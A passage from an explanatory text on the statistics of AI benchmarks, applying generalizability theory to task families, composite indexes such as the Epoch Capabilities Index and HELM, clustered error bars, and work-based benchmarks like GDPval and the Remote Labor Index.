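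Adding items to the six families barely reduces the absolute standard error, which is still 0.087 with 5,000 items in each. A test of sixty families with five items each has only 300 items, a tenth as many as the 3,000-item test, but its standard error is lower, at 0.035. It may not take less work to build, because somebody has to write instructions and a scoring rule for each new family, whereas more items of a familiar kind are usually easy to get.

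The worst case is a test with a single family. If all 3,000 items were bugs, Eρ² would be 0.40, but the tester could not estimate the system-by-family interaction and would report 0.999. That figure would be correct for the claim that some systems are better than others at fixing bugs.

The advantage of sixty families depends on the size of the system-by-family component. If it were 0.002 instead of 0.015, six families would give an Eρ² of 0.96, and the tester wouldn't need more. The calculation also assumes that families are drawn at random from the declared universe. Sixty kinds of programming task would give a high coefficient for programming but no information about contracts. Six families are also too few to estimate how much families vary. Under the usual normal assumptions, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.4 to six times the estimate, so a tester with only six families can't be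 sure how large the error is.

### Systems that pass nearly every item

Eρ² and Φ summarize a whole group of systems, and a test can rank the group well while failing to separate its best members. *Conditional reliability* is the reliability of a test at one level of ability. Stanford AIMS Lab defines it as

ρ(θ) = 1 − 1 / [I(θ) × σ²(θ)], where I(θ) = Σ P(1 − P)

Here θ is a system's ability, σ²(θ) is the variance of ability across systems, and P is the chance that a system of ability θ passes a given item. The sum I(θ), over all the items, is the test's *information* at that ability. An item the system has an even chance of passing adds 0.25, while one it passes 99% of the time adds about 0.01, because a tester learns very little from a nearly certain result.

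On a test of 100 equally difficult items, with the variance of ability set to 1, the information is 25 and the conditional reliability is 0.96 for a system that passes half of the items. The reliability falls to 0.89 for a system that passes 90%. For one that passes 99%, the information is 0.99 and the reliability is about zero. The test therefore measures average systems well but can't reliably tell the best ones apart, and the overall coefficient will still be high if most of the systems studied are average. Raising the reliability at 99% to 0.90 would take about a thousand items of that difficulty.

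Leading systems also often have similar scores, which lowers the coefficient even on a test where no system is near the maximum score. In the imaginary example, suppose that the universe scores of the top five systems have a standard deviation of about two points, or a variance of 0.0005. With sixty families, Eρ² is 0.64 among those five, compared with 0.97 for the full group. With six families, it is 0.17 among the five.

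*FlavourBench* (2026), a benchmark of 534 cooking tasks, has an overall generalizability coefficient of 0.936. The paper also reranks the models on 5,000 random half-size subsets of the tasks. The new rankings were usually close to the full ranking (median correlation 0.952), but the top model kept first place in only 46.1% of the subsets. The benchmark is therefore reliable for sorting strong models from weak ones, but the paper warns against using it to name a single winner.

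When the leading systems pass almost every item, the textbook remedy is to choose items they have a moderate chance of failing. This makes the systems easier to tell apart, but it can also change the universe of tasks being sampled. If the claim is about ordinary office work, and the best systems now do nearly all of it, a test made up of the hardest cases will separate them on work that few people need. The near-tie on ordinary items was then the correct result for the claim about office work.

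### What published G studies varied

Most published G studies of language models vary the scoring pipeline but keep the kind of task fixed, so they measure scoring noise more than generality. Messing's study is one of the broadest, with separate analyses of safety classification, multiple-choice questions and votes on chatbot answers, and supplementary analyses of ideology and propaganda labelling.

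The safety analysis used AILuminate, a benchmark that tests whether a model's replies are unsafe. Four models answered 36 prompts, giving 141 usable items, and three judge models marked the answers under five wordings of the instructions. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the error variance in the average safety score, disagreements between judges about particular items for another 16.7%, and the wording of the instructions by itself for less than 0.5%. Going from one judge and one wording to three of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using all five wordings with three judges and eight repeats would cut it by another 5% at 120 times the cost. In the safety and ideology analyses, the usual standard errors were 53–70% smaller than those that included the whole pipeline.

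MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions with an answer key, gave very different results. Messing ran three models on 200 questions, with four prompt wordings, three temperatures and eight repeats. Variation among questions within the same category made up 72.2% of the error variance, variation between categories 7.7%, and prompt wording 2.7%. Messing excluded a fifth wording that left out the instruction to answer with a letter, because many answers to it were cut off. Including it and scoring the cut-off answers as wrong would have raised the share for prompt wording to 70%. Whether prompts look like a trivial facet or the dominant one therefore depended on whether one badly written prompt belonged in the universe, which can't be determined statistically.

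More data can make the usual confidence interval less accurate. Messing drew samples of matches from the chatbot comparison site Chatbot Arena and scored them with a single judge and a single wording. The nominal 95% intervals were reasonably accurate with 100 matches per sample, but with 2,000 they contained the average over all judges and wordings only 78% of the time, because the extra matches narrowed the interval around one judge's verdicts.

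Other studies of graders agree that the choice of judge matters, but not on how much:

- In *CyclicJudge* (2026), the largest source of variation in a single mark on the chat benchmark MT-Bench was the question. Averaging over many questions shrank that source, but with one judge the judge's own harshness didn't shrink at all, and it accounted for more than 94% of the variance in the benchmark score.
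- *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) compares models from several providers that rated the same texts. Real differences between texts made up only 34.4% of the variance. Consistent differences between providers made up 33.4%, and the rest was mostly disagreement about particular texts.
- *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) attributes 8.7% of the variance overall to the judge. For summaries the figure was 43.8%, and for machine translation 0.6%.

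The last result makes it hard to estimate grader error once and reuse the figure, because even the grader component depends on the family. A tester with sixty families would have to check the graders in many of them.

Differences between repeated runs usually matter little. *L2-Bench* (2026) ran each of 1,000 language-teaching tasks three times, and differences between tasks made up 85–92% of the variance. *Brittlebench* (2026) studies the effects of rewording prompts, but it has only one run for each wording of each item. Its figure for the effect of wording therefore also includes any variation between runs and is an upper bound.

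Some leaderboards nevertheless base their intervals only on reruns, including the one for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Messing reanalyzed 22,198 attempts by 17 models under six scaffolds and estimated that the fit between a model and a scaffold shifts the model's score by about 3.5 points. The published intervals did not overlap for four of the sixteen pairs of models adjacent in the ranking. When the intervals also accounted for variation across tasks and scaffolds, they overlapped for all sixteen pairs.

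### G studies of automated rating

In another group of studies, the AI system is the grader and the object of measurement is a student's essay. Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, had two people and seven AI models mark four pieces of writing by each of thirty students of Chinese. The human raters were more reliable overall, and the models did better on stories than on emails. Gui (2026), in *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions*, built 24 versions of an essay-scoring program, each with a different design, and applied them to two essays by each of 300 candidates. The dependability coefficient, Φ, was about 0.76. Both studies used the AI only for marking, so their tasks are a sample of what students can write.

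*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) gives the clearest account of how these three factors together affect the reliability of scores. It simulates three models each scoring 120 written requests five times under each of four prompts. Repeated runs of a single configuration, meaning one model with one prompt, agreed closely, with coefficients of 0.91 to 0.94. But when prompts and models also counted as sources of error, the generalizability coefficient (Eρ²) for one run of one configuration was only 0.74, and five runs raised it only to 0.78. Four calls split across two prompts and two models gave 0.88. With four prompts and three models, treating the models as fixed raised the coefficient from 0.93 to 0.98, but the result then applies only to those three models.

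Kishore also built a flaw into the data by having all the simulated models give extra marks for length. Because the models shared this bias, it counted as a real difference between responses and raised the coefficients. Only a comparison with the human marks exposed it. A G study of AI systems would miss a shared bias in the same way. If every task family in a test rewards an irrelevant trait, such as familiarity with the format of benchmark questions, systems with that trait will look more general.

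### Studies that varied the kind of task

NIST's *New Report*, a summary of statistical guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. In tests of 22 models, some pairs differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in accuracy on the wider universe. This approach treats the benchmark's questions as a sample, but the universe contains only questions like them, so it is narrow if the benchmark is narrow.

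Two studies went further and treated the benchmark as a facet. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analyzed more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks and attributed about 43% of the variance to differences between benchmarks. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) came closer to the design that a claim of generality needs. It treated models as the object of measurement and both scaffolds and benchmarks as random facets, because Gringras wanted to know whether a model's position would hold if either changed.

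Gringras tested six models on four safety benchmarks, which covered social bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and *sycophancy*, the habit of agreeing with the user. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, producing 60,112 scored answers. The G study used the five models with complete data. Its coefficient for the average safety score was 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. The model-by-benchmark interaction made up 58.8% of the random variance. The models' rankings changed so much between benchmarks that the average was a poor guide to how they would rank on four other benchmarks.

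Scaffolds had little effect on average, accounting for 0.5% of the variance in individual answers, but they had large opposite effects on some models. One scaffold split each question into parts for separate copies of the model and dropped the multiple-choice options in the process. On the same sycophancy questions, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

Enlarging the design would raise the coefficient only slowly. Gringras projected 0.51 for eight scaffolds and twelve benchmarks. The published figures imply that reaching 0.80 would take between 45 and 50 benchmarks, though an estimate based on five models isn't that precise. The coefficient also depends heavily on which benchmarks are included. Removing the sycophancy benchmark raises it from 0.25 to 0.58.

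Neither study drew its benchmarks from a declared list or by a rule. Hardy and colleagues used the six on an existing leaderboard, and Gringras chose four and treated them as if they were random. Their results are good evidence that the system-by-family component can be large, but they can't show how large it is across the tasks that people mean by "general". Messing says that the method can't show whether the items cover what the tester wants to measure. In Messing's example, a toxicity benchmark with no coded hate speech produces precise but incomplete estimates.

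## The fixed-list view: an index that speaks only for its own tasks

Hardy and Gringras both treated a handful of benchmarks as a facet, though neither had drawn them from a larger list. On the fixed-list view, an index is a weighted list of tasks and a score describes performance on those tasks, so they need not be treated as a sample. The decathlon works this way. Its ten events are not a random draw from all sports. A points table sets how much a second in the 1,500 metres is worth, and the athlete with the most points is the best decathlete. Calling the winner the world's greatest athlete is a further claim that needs further evidence.

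### Why test makers like a fixed list

The main advantage of a fixed list is that every system is tested on the same tasks. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), by Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, introduced HELM, a test suite built at Stanford University. Before HELM, developers had tested the average model on only 17.9% of the suite's core scenarios, and some well-known models had no scenario in common. The Stanford team raised the average to 96% by running the tests itself.

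Comparisons are also more precise when systems take the same test. In the hypothetical G study, two systems took the same six task families, and the standard error of the gap between their scores was 7.1 points. If each had taken its own six, the standard error would have been about 12.3 points, because one system might have drawn an easier set.

A fixed list also makes results reproducible, which Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, another chapter of its textbook, gives as the advantage of fixed items. It gives contamination (items leaking into training data) and saturation (scores bunching near the maximum) as the drawbacks. Adding new items helps with both problems but makes old and new scores harder to compare. LiveCodeBench, for example, keeps adding programming problems newer than the models' training data. It now has 1,055, but some older models were tested on only 713 or 880 of them.

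Finally, an index's makers can keep their claims modest. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) listed "broad coverage and recognition of incompleteness" among the principles of HELM. Artificial Analysis warns in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* that the Intelligence Index may not apply to every use, but in the next sentence it calls the index "a more useful synthesis comparison between language models than any other metric".

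### What fixing the tasks does to the mathematics

If a tester fixes the five California tasks, Ana's universe score is no longer her average over all science tasks. It is her average over these five, across all the raters who might have marked them. Her knack for the rocks is now part of what the tester wants to measure. The person-by-task component therefore moves out of the error and into the universe-score variance, as Brennan shows:

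σ²(τ) = σ²(p) + σ²(pt)/5 = 0.298 + 0.099 = 0.397

σ²(δ) = σ²(pr)/3 + σ²(ptr)/15 = 0.010

Here σ²(τ) is the universe-score variance under whichever claim the tester makes. The component for task difficulty also drops out of the absolute error, because every version of the test has the same five tasks. Absolute error is then only 0.011, and the coefficients become:

Eρ² = 0.397 / (0.397 + 0.010) = 0.98

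Φ = 0.397 / (0.397 + 0.011) = 0.97

With random tasks they were 0.73 and 0.70. The data are the same, and only the claim has narrowed. The change is largest for short tests:

| Tasks, with three raters | Eρ² if tasks are random | Eρ² if tasks are fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| 50 | 0.96 | over 0.99 |

A test containing only the rocks task gets 0.94, which is correct if the tester wants to know only who is good at that task. The arithmetic is the same as in Brennan's "problem of one", except that the tester has fixed the task on purpose. The two columns converge as the test gets longer, because with fifty randomly drawn tasks the average over the list is close to the average over the universe.

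A simple product connects the two coefficients:

Eρ² (random) = Eρ² (fixed) × σ²(p) / [σ²(p) + σ²(pt)/n]

For five tasks, 0.73 is 0.98 × 0.75. The first factor shows how well the marks measure performance on the tasks in the test. The second shows how well those n tasks stand for the universe, and no amount of extra marking improves it. For one task, the second factor is only 0.38. (Brennan points out the same relationship for one task and one rater, where 0.84 × 0.38 gives 0.32.)

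The effect is larger in the hypothetical AI test of six families with 500 items each. If the families are fixed and only the items are random, Eρ² rises from 0.80 to 0.998 and the absolute standard error falls from 8.7 points to 0.7. A company could truthfully publish an error bar of less than a point and still have little idea how the system would do on six other kinds of work.

Even for someone who cares only about the tasks on the list, changes in performance from one occasion to another are error, and they were large in the May and October study. Each California student did each task once, so the 0.98 means that three other raters would give the same written answers much the same marks. It doesn't show whether the students would do as well a week later. Repeating the test is easier for AI testers, who can usually run a system again for the cost of the computing.

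Brennan thinks treating tasks as random is almost always preferable, and adds that investigators sometimes treat them as fixed without realising it. The exception is a decision that concerns only the tasks on the list. Suppose a law firm wants software for four jobs, has a good test of each, and will use the system for nothing else. The firm would be wrong to count differences between systems on those four jobs as noise, because those differences are what it is paying for.

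### How four current indexes choose their tasks

Version 5.0.1 of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, current since November 2026, averages nine evaluations in four categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. Each category counts for 25%. The company chose these equal weights by its own judgment. In version 4.1, it weighted agent tasks at 34% and the general category at 18%.

The weights on individual items are much less even. CritPt's 40 research-level physics problems share 10% of the index, while AA-Omniscience's 3,000 factual questions share 15%, so one physics problem counts as much as fifty factual questions. Another 15% goes to AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects. Its 91 tasks come from only four fictional business scenarios, and tasks within a scenario share files.

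How scores are converted also affects the weights. The AA-Briefcase result is an Elo rating, the kind used in chess, which the company converts by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. A lead of 200 Elo points therefore adds 1.5 points to the index. Dividing by 1,000 instead would make the same lead add 3 points.

Artificial Analysis prefers tasks that distinguish the leading systems from one another. Artificial Analysis (2026) said in June that the new agent tests in version 4.1 would "better separate frontier models", meaning the most capable ones. In October it cut CritPt from 70 problems to 40 by removing the 30 that seven frontier models had solved in all five attempts. A system that solves all of those 30 and half of the other 40 scores 71% on the old list and 50% on the new one. Both scores are accurate, and the gap between them depends on which systems the company happened to test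 before the cut.

Between January and November 2026, the company dropped six of the ten benchmarks in the index and replaced the other four with new versions. Scores within one version of the index are comparable, but a score of 60 in November measures performance on different tasks than a score of 60 in January.

The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which drew on 41 benchmarks in mid-2026, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. In its notes on the index, Epoch AI says it looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. Models don't all take the same tests. Epoch AI includes any model with at least four benchmark scores between 0.1 and 0.9, and uses the tests that models have in common to put everything on one scale.

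Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score it expects model m to get on benchmark b:

performance(m, b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_b × [C_m − D_b]))

C is the model's capability, or ECI, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, or how sharply scores rise with capability. Epoch estimates all three together from the published scores. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI's slope is 0.21 and WeirdML's is only 0.08. Raising a score from 20% to 80% therefore takes about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and 35 on WeirdML.

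Epoch's formula implicitly weights the benchmarks. A benchmark's influence on a model's ECI is roughly proportional to the square of the benchmark's slope divided by the square of its noise, which is how far models' scores scatter around the benchmark's curve. If ARC-AGI and WeirdML were equally noisy, ARC-AGI would count about seven times as much for a model near their shared difficulty. A benchmark that ranks models differently from the rest of the list will scatter more, so the formula gives less weight to the skills least like the others. Epoch acknowledges that highly specialised models may get low scores.

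Each ECI comes with a 90% interval that accounts for the scatter, so it covers some of the system-by-benchmark interaction that an interval based only on reruns would miss. But Epoch assumes that a model's deviations on different benchmarks are independent. That is doubtful when many of the benchmarks test programming or mathematics, because a model that does unusually well on one such test will probably do unusually well on others.

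Epoch also makes a broader claim than the fixed-list view allows. It compares the ECI to an IQ test and says the index aims to capture an underlying capability useful across many tasks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, describes using the same model to forecast future capabilities and look for sudden acceleration in progress. Few people would want those forecasts if they covered only a list of 41 benchmarks.

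For HELM, Liang and colleagues started from a classification of the possible uses of language models by task, subject matter and language. They chose sixteen core scenarios from it for coverage and feasibility, and noted gaps, such as question answering in neglected dialects of English. Nine of the sixteen scenarios test question answering, one of six kinds of use. The leaderboard ranked models by how often they beat other models, averaged equally over scenarios, so question answering made up 56% of the weight.

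For efficiency, Stanford CRFM's *HELM Lite* (2023), a smaller suite, limited translation to five languages into English. Stanford HAI had described HELM as a map that the team would continually update, but under HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers have maintained the software since 1 June 2026 and will add no new evaluations to the leaderboards. The maintainers warn that some scenarios may stop working because they depend on outside services, so even an unchanged list can become impossible to repeat.

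**OmniaBench.** Shen, Fu, Xin and colleagues (2026), mostly from Huawei and Peking University, built *OmniaBench* to test general agents. They used app stores, product documents and industry classifications to sort the uses of agents into 354 narrow domains. Of the four indexes, this one comes closest to having a sampling frame. The 644-task leaderboard set includes one multi-turn task from each domain, chosen for having the longest chain of tool calls rather than at random. It also includes most of their tasks of three other types: 200 single-turn requests, 60 scheduling and optimisation problems, and 30 programming-style procedures.

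Every task counts equally, so each type's weight depends on how many tasks of that type the team ended up with. The open model GLM-5.2 comes third under this weighting, with 56.8%. If the four types counted equally, it would drop to seventh, because it solved only 27% of the optimisation problems. Claude Sonnet 5 would still be first.

| | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index 5.0.1 | Epoch AI Capabilities Index | HELM core suite | *OmniaBench* leaderboard set |
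|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universe named | Knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge | A broad capability useful across many tasks | Uses of language models | Consumer, business and employee uses of agents |
| Sampling frame | None stated | None stated | A classification of scenarios, with known gaps | 354 domains |
| Selection rule | Company's judgment, favouring tests that separate leading models | Diverse, valuable, unsaturated, widely used | Coverage and feasibility | Longest task in each domain, plus most tasks of three other types |
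| Weights | 5–15% per evaluation | Implied by fitted slopes and noise | Equal per scenario | Equal per task |
| Task families | 9 evaluations | 41 benchmarks | 16 scenarios | 354 domains |
| Error bars, and what they cover | One to five runs per item, and no interval for the choice of evaluations | 90% interval, covering scatter around the fitted curves | No interval for the overall ranking | Spread over repeated runs, for two models only |

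None of the four teams drew its tasks at random. Bean and colleagues found that convenience sampling is also common in individual benchmarks. One of their examples is a benchmark that reuses questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition. AIME doesn't allow calculators, so its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, and a model's score on them is a poor guide to how it handles awkward numbers. An index is affected by choices like this in its benchmarks, as well as by the choices its own makers add.

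### Miller's error bars

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Anthropic, 2024), Evan Miller proposed that testers treat the questions in a benchmark as a sample from a larger, unseen population of similar questions, rather than as the whole population. Every score then needs a standard error. For independent questions, this is the standard deviation of the question scores divided by the square root of the number of questions.

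Questions are often not independent. A reading benchmark might have ten questions about each passage, and a system that misreads a passage may get all ten wrong. Miller therefore adds a term for questions from the same group, or *cluster*:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)

Here n is the number of questions and s̄ is the average score. The sum runs over every pair of different questions i and j in the same cluster, counting each pair in both orders. If a benchmark has 100 passages with ten questions each, and scores on questions about the same passage correlate at 0.3, the clustered standard error is 1.9 times the simple one. On some popular benchmarks, Miller found clustered standard errors more than three times as large as the simple ones.

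Miller also recommends comparing two systems question by question. If both do badly on the same questions, the shared difficulty cancels out, which is a statistical reason to give them the same test, as the fixed-list view proposes. He found correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between leading models' scores on the same questions. At a correlation of 0.5, comparing question by question halves the variance of the estimated gap between their scores.

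These methods would change how people read the current indexes. The top four models on OmniaBench are within about two points of each other, and the simple standard error of each score is about 1.9 points. The team's measure of stability, the spread over repeated runs of two models, doesn't include this error. For AA-Briefcase, the natural cluster is the business scenario, and four scenarios are too few for a reliable standard error.

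Miller's intervals cover only the population the clusters come from. With the six-family test, a tester who clusters by bug report will get an error of about one point. A tester who clusters by family will get an error close to the G study's 8.7 points, though the estimate will be rough with six clusters. Clustering by family has the same effect as declaring families random, so the tester still has to decide which universe the claim covers.

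### The fixed-effect fallacy

Psychologists had this argument about words fifty years earlier. Suppose an experimenter tests whether people read nouns faster than verbs by timing fifty people on twenty nouns and twenty verbs. A standard test shows that the difference would probably appear with fifty other people. But if three of the verbs happened to be rare, the difference might vanish with twenty other verbs.

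Herbert Clark called this mistake "the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy" in a 1973 paper of that name. Experimenters treated people as a sample and words as a fixed list, and then published conclusions about language. Clark recommended two tests. The first, F₁, compares the difference with its variation across people, and the second, F₂, compares it with its variation across words. A combined figure, min F′, allows for both:

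min F′ = (F₁ × F₂) / (F₁ + F₂)

In a fairly large experiment, an F of about 4 counts as statistically significant. If F₁ is 9 and F₂ is 3, min F′ is only 2.25. The experimenter can be confident that the result would hold for other people reading these words, but not for other people reading other words.

Experimenters pick their words by hand, so it is fair to object that a test shouldn't treat those words as a random sample. But if the words aren't a sample, the experiment covers only those forty words, and the experimenter has no statistical grounds for a claim about how people read nouns in general.

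Tal Yarkoni revived the argument in *The Generalizability Crisis* (2022) and extended it to tasks, settings and almost everything else experimenters hold constant. One of his examples is the finding that people who describe a face in words become worse at recognising it. Dozens of laboratories jointly repeated the experiment with more than a thousand people, who all watched the same video of a bank robbery. This gave a very precise estimate of the effect for that video. Yarkoni argued that the interval for the general claim should be far wider to account for uncertainty about untested videos.

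AI testers are in the same position when they run a system many times on one benchmark. The fallacy lies in the wording of the conclusion, and a fixed-list claim avoids it if it names the list. Testers can safely say "This system has the highest score on version 5.0.1 of the Intelligence Index," but not "This system is the most intelligent."

### Reading an index as evidence about other tasks

Hardly anyone reads an index only as a description of its contents. Artificial Analysis itself reuses most of the same evaluations to rank models for particular professions. Its *Capability Indexes Methodology* uses AA-Briefcase, a test with four business scenarios, to measure how well models run legal matters in the Legal Index and pharmacy workflows in the Healthcare Index. The company may be right that a system that does well on those scenarios will do well in a pharmacy, but it needs evidence of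 that from pharmacies.

Some evidence suggests that index results carry over to other tasks. Epoch AI found that the benchmarks it compared had an average rank correlation of 0.73, so systems that do well on one usually do well on another. The Spearman–Brown formula is a reasonable guide to how broader indexes would compare, because each added benchmark brings new tasks. It implies that an average of nine such benchmarks should correlate at about 0.96 with an average of nine others from the same pool. Almost any broad index is good enough for a buyer choosing between a leading system and one from three years earlier.

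The same calculation is much less reassuring about the leaders. If the variance between systems were a tenth as large, with everything else unchanged, the correlation between the two sets of nine would fall to about 0.71. Epoch also warns that each of its correlations is based on few observations. The pool contains only benchmarks people chose to build, so the 0.96 doesn't extend to work that nobody has turned into a benchmark. On Gringras's four safety benchmarks, which are further from the usual tests of knowledge and coding, the coefficient was only 0.25.

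Publishing the list can also weaken the evidence. Epoch notes that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, and that makers of open-weight models seem to do so more aggressively. Training a system on tasks like those in an index will raise its score, and the score will still accurately describe its performance on the list. But its gain on other tasks may be much smaller. Measuring the difference requires testing the system on tasks the developer didn't know about.

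## The work view: jobs and occupations as the universe

The work view takes its universe of tasks from lists that labour statisticians have compiled over decades to describe what people do for a living. The makers of an AI index, by contrast, choose its tasks themselves, usually with AI systems in mind. On the work view, a system is general to the extent that it can do the work that employers and clients pay for. OpenAI took this view in its 2018 charter, which defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work".

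The main list for the United States is O\*NET, a public database from the Department of Labor. It covers 1,016 occupations and names the tasks in each one, such as preparing adjusting journal entries for accountants. Survey ratings show how relevant, important and frequent each task is. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes employment and pay under the same occupation codes, which testers can use as weights.

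With these two sources, a tester could draw occupations at random, with probability proportional to their total pay, and then draw tasks within each occupation in proportion to how often workers do them. A plain average of the scores would estimate performance across the US wage bill, and a G study could estimate its standard error. Two prominent benchmarks of paid work, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, each start from a published list and narrow it by stated rules, though neither samples at random.

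### GDPval: from sectors to tasks

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, describe how a team at OpenAI built the benchmark in stages:

1. The team took the nine sectors that each produced more than 5% of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024. Together they produced about 76% of it.
2. It assigned each occupation to the sector that employs the most people in it, and had the model GPT-4o label the O\*NET tasks as digital or not. An occupation stayed in if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, after weighting by the O\*NET ratings.
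3. In each sector, it kept the five remaining occupations with the highest total pay. Retail has only four, so the total is 44 occupations, which earn about $3 trillion a year.
4. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, based on their own work. That makes 1,320 tasks, of which OpenAI has published 220.

In one published task, the system plays a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii and has to turn a list of steps and some screenshots into a formatted booking procedure. The tasks take an experienced professional about seven hours on average.

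Professionals from the same occupation graded the public tasks by comparing unlabeled work from a model and a human expert, then choosing the better version or calling a tie. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Two human graders agreed 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with the humans 66% of the time.

Anyone can repeat the first three stages, but the fourth depends on which parts of their work the experts thought of. The public tasks involve only 208 of the 1,470 O\*NET tasks the team counted. The 44 occupations are the digital ones with the highest total pay in their sectors, so they can't represent the other occupations as a random sample could.

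Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first *GDPval* tests, where graders rated 47.6% of its work as good as the expert's or better. By February 2026 the top score was 74%, from GPT-5.2 Pro, according to *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026). Patwardhan and colleagues' 2026 update to *GDPval* gives about the same figure for the best model.

Artificial Analysis (2026) tested the later models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 on the same GDPval tasks in September. Brand and Burnham explain that in this version an AI judge compares models with one another, so the test can rank them but can't show how often they match a professional.

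### The Remote Labor Index: from a freelance market to projects

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, and the company Scale AI started instead with jobs that clients had already bought. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) write in *Remote Labor Index* that they rejected O\*NET because its occupations describe the continuing duties of long-term employees, and its finest categories of activity include items as generic as "Read materials to determine needed actions". They used the 64 categories of remote work on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers.

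They cut the 64 categories to 43 by dropping work that needs physical labour, a team, or contact with the client, and work that nobody can judge immediately, such as improving a website's search ranking. Then they hired 358 freelancers, who sold them 550 past projects for an average of $41 each. After cleaning these and adding a few dozen from elsewhere, they had 240 projects from 23 categories. The average project had taken a professional 28.9 hours and cost $633. Typical projects include 3D models, floor plans, animated advertisements and music.

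Three evaluators compare the AI's work on each project with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The *automation rate* is the share of projects that pass.

The best automation rate on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* was 2.5% in October 2025, from the agent Manus. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Import AI (2026) reported the first figure for Fable 5, 16.1%, in July. The RLI leaderboard has no confidence intervals, but with 240 projects the simple standard error of Fable 5's score is about 2.4 points.

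Part of the rise may come from better scaffolds. In 2025, one of the main scaffolds stopped after an hour by default. The 2026 runs allowed up to 24 hours per project, gave the models more than thirty professional applications, and added a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. Testers would have to run the old models in the new scaffolds to separate the effect of better scaffolds from that of better models.

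The Center for AI Safety also tried an AI judge, which it tuned on older models. The judge gave GPT-5.5 a rate of 17.9%, nearly three times the human figure. It ranked the models almost correctly, so its relative error was small, but its absolute error was large.

Both benchmarks are meant to measure economically valuable work, but their results in the same month were very different. GPT-5's win rate on GDPval was about 39%, while its automation rate on the Remote Labor Index was 1.7%. Brand and Burnham point out that GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, while the Remote Labor Index leans towards multimedia work, where models are weaker. The Remote Labor Index also left out content writing because AI systems could already do many such projects. Excluding them has a large effect when scores are low. Manus passed about six of the 240 projects. If the index had included twenty writing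 projects and Manus had passed them all, its rate would have been about 10%.

### Where agent benchmarks and the labour market differ

O\*NET can also show what existing benchmarks leave out. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya, et al., 2026) matches 72,342 tasks from 43 AI agent benchmarks to O\*NET's 23 job families and 41 work activities (called "skills" in the paper).

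The researchers first sampled from the larger benchmarks, stopping when new examples no longer added much coverage, which left 10,288 tasks. A language model then read each task and chose the matching jobs and skills. Two people checked 90 of the results, and agreement was about 90%. Finally, the researchers compared the distribution of examples with employment and pay from the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

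The 43 benchmarks together covered 56.5% of the job families, which works out at 13 of the 23, and 85.4% of the skills. Most of the examples fell into computing and mathematics, a family that employs 7.6% of US workers. The main gap isn't simply a result of testing computer programs on computer work, because other desk jobs hardly appear either:

| Job family | Share of the work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
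|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

Measured by pay, the gap is widest in management, which is highly paid and almost entirely digital. Few benchmark examples cover low-paid work such as personal care, either. The examples cluster on two skills, getting information and working with computers, which account for 3.1% and 2.4% of employment once the researchers weight workers by how much each skill matters in their jobs. Interpersonal skills barely appear. Wang and colleagues think that developers build benchmarks in areas where tasks are easy to specify and answers are easy to check.

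The exact shares depend on the sampling rule. WorkArena, a benchmark of office software tasks, has 16,833 tasks but contributes only 300, the same number as several benchmarks a twentieth of its size. The study also counts examples without considering how much attention developers give each benchmark. Neither problem is likely to explain a gap as large as the one in management. A better defence of the current mix is that programming skill carries over to other jobs, since software can do parts of many of them. Wang and colleagues accept this, but reply that programming benchmarks don't capture the details of those jobs.

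### Equal weights, employment or pay

Labour statistics provide more than one set of weights, and the choice between them can reverse a ranking, as with the ten-benchmark index. For example, a hypothetical economy has ten workers: two software developers earning $140,000 a year, and four care workers and four shop assistants earning $35,000 each. System A scores 90 on software tasks, 20 on care tasks and 40 on sales tasks. System B scores 55 on all three.

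| Weights | Software | Care | Sales | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 20% | 40% | 40% | 42 | 55 |
| Equal | 33% | 33% | 33% | 50 | 55 |
| Total pay | 50% | 25% | 25% | 60 | 55 |
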